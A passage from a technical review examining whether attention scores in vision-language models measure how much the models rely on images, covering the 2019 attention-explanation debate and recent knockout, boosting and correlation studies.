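| Run with question access | Yes | 87 | 81 | 6 |
| Run with question access | No | 80 | 66 | 14 |
| Run without question access | Yes | 83 | 67 | 16 |
| Run without question access | No | 69 | 33 | 36 |

With the same 64 tokens, blocking the image later did more harm if the question tokens had been unable to attend to it. This is probably because the internal vectors of the question, or of the text that followed it, held visual information that the words did not express. The experiment can't separate these two possibilities, because the replay recomputed both sets of vectors.

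### Comparing attention scores

Answer format can change the attention score without changing reliance. Suppose a model is asked to count the objects in an image. When it answers "2" directly, it gives the image 2% of its attention, for a score of 0.02. When it reasons first, it gives the image 30% for 40 tokens and 5% for the next 40, for a score of 0.175. Adding another object to the image may change both answers to "3", so the model may rely on the image equally in both formats even though the second score is almost nine times the first.

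Training could also raise the score without increasing reliance, if the answer tokens start to collect visual or 3D information that the question tokens collected before. Ma and colleagues' two 3D models could have changed in this way. Measuring attention from the question tokens to the 3D tokens would help to check this, if the 3D tokens come before the question.

Measuring attention only at the final answer can miss a model's use of the image if the model reasons first. *FG-TRACER* (Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues, 2026) applied knockout to three models that captioned photographs, read text in images and answered questions about charts. In captioning and text reading, the models drew directly on the image as they wrote. For charts, the researchers also supplied the model's written reasoning and tested only the final answer. That answer depended mostly on the reasoning, and blocking the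 other text tokens from attending to the image had much less effect than in the other tasks. If a model writes down the heights of two bars and then says which is taller, it uses the chart directly when it writes the heights, so a researcher should measure attention there as well as at the final answer.

Prompt order can affect the attention score because of the causal mask. If the question comes before the image, its tokens cannot contain visual information, so the model has to get that information from the image tokens directly or from tokens after the image when it answers. This fits the earlier result for Qwen3-VL-8B, where blocking the last position from attending to the image lowered accuracy only when the question came first. Moving the question in front of the image may therefore raise the score even if the answer depends on the image just as much as before.

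Using the same number of tokens from each answer removes the direct effect of length, but those tokens may cover different stages of the task. In the synthetic follow-up task, Osaka and colleagues sorted answers by what the model had written in the first 64 tokens. Blocking the image after that point left the number of correct answers at 42 among those that already contained the necessary colours, but reduced it from 27 to 23 among those that had not yet stated anything useful.

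Word choice may affect the average too. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, Saporita and colleagues found that blocking the text from attending to the image lowered the probability of "another" by 70% and "near" by 55%, but "of" by only 2%. These are extreme cases from a list of frequent words. If attention follows a similar pattern, a wordier caption will score lower even when it describes the same objects.

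Knockout results need their own correction for answer length. If blocking the image lowers the probability of each token by 5%, the probability of a 125-token answer falls by 99.8%. Saporita and colleagues avoid this by taking the $L$-th root of an $L$-token answer's probability, which gives a 5% drop at any length.

A partial remedy for the attention score is to also report attention from the question to the image, which requires no extra run. Low values for both would be better evidence of neglect than a low attention score alone. An average over all heads could still hide a few that carry most of the information. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues tested pairs of requests that differed in one word. When they blocked the last token's attention to the text after that word in 20 heads, the difference between the safe and unsafe judgements fell by 33% to 59%.

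## How well the score tracks reliance

By 2019, researchers were arguing over whether attention weights show which inputs a text model uses. Several of their tests also apply to the attention score, and recent studies of multimodal models have found evidence both for and against the score as a measure of reliance.

### The dispute over text models

The models in that dispute classified texts or answered questions about them. Most used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, that processed the text in both directions and produced a vector for each word. A single attention step combined these vectors into a weighted average, and the model based its prediction on that average. A heat map of the weights over a film review seemed to show which words had led the model to classify the review as negative.

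Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that words with high weights in such a heat map should also be important by other measures, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

To test whether attention agrees with other measures, they ranked the words of each text by attention and compared this with two other rankings. The gradient ranking reflects how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in each word's input. The leave-one-out ranking reflects how much the prediction changes when the word is removed, so it measures reliance on that word directly. The table shows the average agreement as Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Ranges cover the different classes in a dataset:

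| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, no LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital summaries) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

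If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was much higher in the models without an LSTM, where each word's vector depends on that word alone. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM causes the mismatch, because the vector at "waste" may contain information from the whole review by the time attention weights it.

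"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether different attention weights change a model's prediction. It shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times, which changed the output for one negative review by a median of only 0.006. It then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals without moving the prediction by more than 0.01. For many texts, it found weights that emphasized entirely different words. The main exception was hospital summaries of patients with diabetes, probably because a few words are enough to determine the diagnosis.

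Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that the weights show how important each vector is to the prediction, regardless of which words the vector's information came from. They applied attention knockout in the model's last attention layer and checked whether the predicted class changed.

"Is Attention Interpretable?" tested a model that sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics by attending to their sentences. In 8.7% of cases, removing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the predicted topic but removing a random sentence did not. The reverse happened in 1.3%. High attention was therefore a sign of importance, but in 89.6% of cases neither removal changed the prediction.

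Serrano and Smith also removed vectors one at a time until the predicted class changed. Removing them in order of attention often took fewer removals than a random order, but ordering them by gradient usually took fewer still. In every model that mixed information between words before attention, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without such mixing, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance.

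### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's finding that attention agrees poorly with other measures, but objected to their experiment with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set those weights by hand, separately for each text, whereas a real model computes its weights with parameters learned along with the rest of the model. Finding other weights that give the same prediction doesn't show that any trained model would produce them, and an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one.

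Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several controls, one of which was to fix all the attention weights at the same value and retrain the model. On a set of news articles, this lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.964 to 0.960. On diabetes summaries, it lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706. They argue that attention can't explain a model's predictions on a task that doesn't need attention, so they dropped the news datasets.

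Another control was to train eight models that differed only in their random starting values. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied a lot between these models, so large differences between the original weights and Jain and Wallace's alternatives are less surprising for this group.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained full models to make nearly the same predictions as the original but with different attention. They could do this, though the weights differed less than the ones Jain and Wallace had set by hand. They then gave both kinds of weights to a simple classifier that processes each word separately. Its F1 scores were:

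| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST (film review sentences) | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple classifier on every dataset, so they must contain information about which words matter. The alternative weights were much less useful on three of the four datasets. Some of the benefit may come from context, since the LSTM had read the whole text before the model computed the weights.

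The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both allow that attention may carry some information about importance, but neither shows that a word's attention weight measures how much the prediction depends on that word.

### From single words to token types

The correlations from 2019 don't apply directly to the attention score. They compare words within one text, while the score adds up the attention on all the perceptual tokens and compares the totals between questions or models. Errors for individual tokens might cancel in the total, or a few attention sinks might dominate it.

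The experiment with alternative weights has to be adapted for the attention score, because shuffling attention among the patches of an image changes the heat map but not the score. The adapted experiment has to test whether attention can move between the image and the text without changing the answer. Editing the keys of visual sinks moved attention this way in several models, with almost no effect on accuracy. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection is weaker here, because the edited models still computed their own attention weights.

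Jain and Wallace's point about mixed information applies more strongly to a transformer, which mixes information between positions in every layer. In LLaVA, the causal mask limits this mixing to one direction. Attention to text tokens may therefore go to visual content they have absorbed, but image tokens can't absorb content from the question.

The comparison between random seeds carries over directly, and it would supply the baseline that Ma and colleagues' before-and-after comparison lacks.

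*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review of the dispute, describes a study in which attention agreed with other importance measures on tasks with two texts, but not on tasks with a single text. A question about an image also has two inputs, so the more encouraging result may apply there. But Jain and Wallace's results for two-text tasks were mixed, with some of the best agreement between attention and leave-one-out scores on SNLI and some of the worst on CNN.

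### Attention peaks within an answer

*Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of attention. It tests two sizes each of LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. Each prompt contains a photograph of a fruit and an unrelated arithmetic puzzle. The model must name the fruit and then solve the puzzle. The two tasks share no information, so it is clear which input each part of the answer needs.

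Gupta and colleagues computed the attention score for each answer token by averaging the attention mass on the image over all layers and heads. They subtracted the average over all answer tokens and examples to discount input tokens that always receive a lot of attention. Attention to the image peaked when the models named the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked when they gave the number. When the instructions reversed the order of the tasks, the order of the peaks also reversed.

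To test whether the peaks mattered, they blocked attention to the image at different steps. One version blocked only the position that was producing the next token. A stricter version blocked every position after the image, which also closes the indirect route through text tokens. The models named the fruit correctly in the following percentages of cases:

| Attention blocked | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
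|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| At the fruit's name, current position only | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| At the fruit's name, all later positions | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| At "The fruit in the image is", all later positions | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

Blocking the image while the model named the fruit greatly reduced accuracy, but blocking it during the introductory words did not. Some of the remaining correct answers were guesses. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, for example, often defaulted to "apple" or "banana". The Qwen models sometimes named the fruit a few words later, once they could attend to the image again.

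This is good evidence that attention to the image rises when these models need it. However, knockout disturbs the model more where attention is high, which may exaggerate the contrast. Attention to the image also stayed high one step after the fruit's name, when the model had just received the name as input and only had to end the sentence. A peak can therefore occur where the model has no obvious need for the image.

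The attention score averages over every step of the answer, and the full answer in the study's main example takes about 19 steps. If attention to the image is 0.10 higher at one step, the average rises by only about 0.005. A model that attended to the fruit at the right step could therefore score almost the same as one that didn't.

### Boosting attention

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether increasing attention improves answers. They used photographs with captions that misstate how two objects relate, such as one saying that a zebra faces away from someone it is facing. The model had to state the relation in the image and the one in the caption. LLaVA-OneVision-7B got both right only 21.3% of the time, and it attended mostly to the caption even when describing the image.

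To boost the image, they multiplied its attention weights by a factor $\beta$ and rescaled all the weights to sum to 1. If the image's attention mass was $m$, it becomes:

$$m' = \frac{\beta m}{1 - m + \beta m}$$

With $m = 0.05$ and $\beta = 23$, for example, the mass rises to 0.55, an elevenfold increase. Gupta and colleagues used increases of about this size. In one condition they boosted the image throughout the answer. In another, they boosted the image only at the first token of the image's relation, and the caption only at the first token of the caption's relation. The accuracies were (in %):

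| Model | Measure | No boost | Image boosted throughout | Timed boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Image relation | 24.3 | 15.1 | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Both relations | 21.3 | 8.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Image relation | 31.3 | 31.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Both relations | 28.5 | 16.5 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image relation | 55.7 | 29.0 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Both relations | 50.7 | 16.1 | 53.4 |

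The timed boost helped every model and more than doubled LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the image. This suggests that attention at the right moment can make a model use the image better.

The constant boost results count against average attention as a measure of reliance. The constant boost must have raised average attention to the image far more than the timed boost did, so the score would rank it first of the three conditions. Yet it made two of the three models much worse at describing the image and hardly changed the third. Accuracy is not the same as reliance, since a disrupted model may still depend on the image while getting it wrong, but it would be hard to argue that the constantly boosted model uses its images best.

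### Attention on questions that need the image

Wu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B attended less to the image on questions it couldn't answer without it, the opposite of what would happen if the attention score tracked reliance. They sorted questions from MMMU-Pro by MDI, the ratio of attention per text token to attention per image token, and divided them into five equal groups. They measured how much each group needed the image by comparing the model's accuracy with all the image tokens and with none.

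In the group with the lowest MDIs (0.7 to 1.8), accuracy was 15% with the image and 20% without it. In the group with the highest MDIs (6.0 to 15.6), accuracy was 30% with the image and 10% without it. The model therefore gave image tokens the least attention, relative to text tokens, on the questions where the image helped most. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model's attention poorly matches what the questions require, but they advise caution because they tested only one model on one benchmark.

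A simpler explanation is that the questions differed in length. If the image always receives 40% of the attention, spread over 576 tokens, and the text receives the other 60%, the MDI is 3.6 with 240 text tokens and 14.4 with 60. Short questions such as "What does this diagram show?" are also the ones a model is least likely to answer without the image. Question length alone could therefore make the MDI rise with the need for the image. Repeating the analysis with the image's total share of attention would test this.

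The result may also rest on few questions. Wu and colleagues don't give the size of the groups, but the accuracies they state are all multiples of 5%, as they would be if each group had 20 questions. In that case, the difference would be one question in the lowest group and four in the highest.

A drop in accuracy is also an incomplete measure of reliance. In the lowest group, the image appears to have changed some right answers to wrong ones, which would still be reliance.

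### Sharp attention and correct answers

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested the related belief that a model is more likely to be right when its attention is concentrated on one part of the image. For each answer from LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, they measured how widely attention was spread over the image and how many separate areas received the most attention.

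Neither measure predicted whether the answer was correct. Across 3,090 examples, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of areas and −0.012 for the spread. The 95% confidence interval for the number of areas ran from −0.034 to 0.036, so even a weak correlation is unlikely. When asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, PaliGemma attended to a single compact area but wrongly answered "no".

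Attention patterns contained some information about correctness, but a person could not see it in a heat map. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 72.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. A probe on the model's internal vectors did so 95.6% of the time on POPE.

Mann and colleagues also masked the 30% of patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. The models therefore relied on at least some of these patches, even though the pattern of attention didn't show whether they would answer correctly. The main results don't compare this with masking random patches. Lan and colleagues' results suggest that removing random patches would reduce accuracy less, but they used different test questions.

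Mann and colleagues compared the shape of attention with the correctness of answers, and did not test attention mass or reliance. They rescaled the attention within each image to sum to 1 before measuring its shape, so a model that gave the image 1% of its attention would get the same result as one that gave it 60% in the same pattern. Zhang, Peng and colleagues did use attention mass in their test of LEO, but they also compared it with correctness rather than reliance.

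### Removing heads that copy the prompt

If attention tracks reliance, a change that makes a model follow the image more closely should also raise its attention to the image. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides a test. The study gave three models photographs of objects they could count correctly, with prompts that overstated the number. For example, a model asked to "describe the four waterlilies" in a photograph of three might describe four.

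The researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average, and recorded how often the model switched to the true count. They then disabled the most effective heads together, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models. The last column of the table gives the rise in attention to the image in whichever layer changed most:

| Model | Answers with the prompt's number (%) | Answers with the true number (%) | Largest rise in image attention |
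|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6 → 1.4 | 45.7 → 77.8 | 0.121 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5 → 3.2 | 37.7 → 70.7 | 0.053 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1 → 10.2 | 30.5 → 70.9 | 0.037 |

Disabling random heads in the same layers had much smaller effects. Disabling the selected heads also affected answers to questions about colour. When a prompt gave the wrong colour for an object, LLaVA-OneVision repeated the error in 99% of its answers with these heads active and in 5% with them disabled.

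Attention and behaviour moved in the same direction in all three models, which supports the score. But the model with the smallest rise in attention, Janus-Pro, had the largest gain in true counts (40 percentage points), and the one with the largest rise, LLaVA-OneVision, had the smallest gain (32 points). Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the comparison uses a different layer in each.

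The increases are also weak evidence about the overall attention score. LLaVA-OneVision-7B has 28 layers, so if attention rose by 0.121 in one and stayed the same in the others, the score would rise by only 0.004.

The study concludes, partly from the small change in attention, that disabling the heads mainly stopped Janus-Pro from copying the prompt and did not increase its reliance on the image. But the prompt overstated the number by anything from one to five, so it didn't reveal the true number. Janus-Pro gave the true number 71% of the time, so it must have been getting it from the image. If reliance means how much the answer depends on the image, Janus-Pro's reliance clearly increased, and the small change in attention was a poor measure of the increase.

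It is also unclear whether the extra attention helped. The most effective heads to disable were in the first layer of each model, and their attention patterns didn't explain what they did. Disabling them may have stopped the copying directly, with the rise in attention as a side effect. The models also wrote different answers with these heads disabled, and attention to the image can vary with the words being written.

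### Scores that training raises directly

A rise in the attention score is weaker evidence of reliance if someone deliberately raised the score. Boosting is the clearest case, because multiplying the attention weights on image tokens raises the score whether or not the model uses the image any better.

Training can do the same thing less visibly. If a developer adds a reward for attention to the image to the usual training objective, the model will tend to raise its score in whatever way interferes least with its answers. One easy way is to move attention from a sink in the text to a sink among the visual tokens, which could raise the score sharply while barely changing the answers.

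A higher score is weaker evidence of increased reliance when training rewards the score directly. Suppose that ordinary training raises the score 90% of the time when reliance increases and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, a higher score makes it 75% likely that reliance increased. If rewarding the score changes those rates to 99% and 95%, a higher score makes an increase in reliance only 51% likely.

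Ma and colleagues' reweighting did not reward attention, so their method did not guarantee the rise in attention they found in the 3D models, and the rise has some value as evidence. That would not be true if a researcher tried several training runs and published the one with the highest attention score.

Intervention tests have a similar weakness. If training rewards a model for giving different answers with and without the image, the model can learn to answer badly whenever the image is blank. A fair test should therefore use a kind of altered input not used in training, such as a realistic image with a different correct answer.

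### Correlating the score with reliance

The most direct way to find out whether the attention score tracks reliance is to measure both on the same questions and calculate the correlation. For each question, a researcher would record the attention score and then measure how much the model's support for its answer falls when the image changes:

$$r = \log p(y \mid x, q) - \log p(y \mid x', q)$$

If the answer's probability is 0.8 with the real image $x$ and 0.2 with the altered image $x'$, $r$ is about 1.39. Attention knockout would be a poor choice for this measurement because the disturbance it causes could produce a correlation by itself.

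Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, calculate this quantity for each answer token, using a blurred image as $x'$. When LLaVA-1.5 names the painter of a picture as "Leonardo da Vinci", words such as "was" and "by" are almost as probable with the blurred image as with the original. The later pieces of the name are too, because the model can predict them from the first piece. Correlating this quantity with attention across tokens would show whether the model attends to the image mainly when it produces the tokens that depend on it. The study doesn't make this comparison, because its heat maps come from altering the image rather than from attention weights.

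Reliance also varies enough between questions that its correlation with average attention can be measured. On MMVP, blurring the image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30% for about a quarter of the questions and by over 70% for more than half. A fair comparison would have to adjust for the length of the question and answer, since both can affect attention.

A correlation across questions would not be enough to support claims about training. Suppose a model gives the image attention masses of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 on three questions, and the values of $r$ are 1, 2 and 3. After training, the masses are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, but the values of $r$ have not changed. The correlation across questions is perfect both times, yet training raised the average score by 0.10 without increasing reliance. To support a claim like Ma and colleagues', researchers would have to save several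 versions of a model during training and check whether changes in the score match changes in $r$.

Comparing different models is harder because they differ in number of layers, number of tokens and answer length. It also takes many models. With five, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.63 for ten.

No published study seems to report these correlations for the attention score. In the closest work, Kim and colleagues compared attention to individual image tokens in LLaVA with the effect of removing them. They removed many combinations of tokens, as they had done with heads, and found a strong correlation after weighting heads and text tokens by importance. This shows that attention can identify which parts of an image matter, but not whether a model relies more on the image when total attention is higher.

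*Beyond Correlation* (2026) also defines the importance of visual tokens by how much masking them changes the output, but uses this to decide which tokens to discard. Wu and colleagues came closer to a test across examples with their five groups of questions, but they used attention per token and changes in accuracy.

How well the score tracks reliance may well depend on the task. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that models could judge safety almost normally when the last position couldn't attend to any visual token. If the score correlated with reliance on such a task, direct attention from that position would be very unlikely to be the cause. A correlation seems more likely on tasks like naming a fruit, where the model takes information from the image as it writes.

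Even a fairly strong correlation would leave a lot of room for error. Suppose that changes in the score and changes in reliance both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a correlation of $\rho$ between them. The probability that they have the same sign is:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

A rise in the score would correctly indicate a rise in reliance about 60% of the time if the two had a correlation of 0.3, and still only about 75% of the time if the correlation were 0.7.
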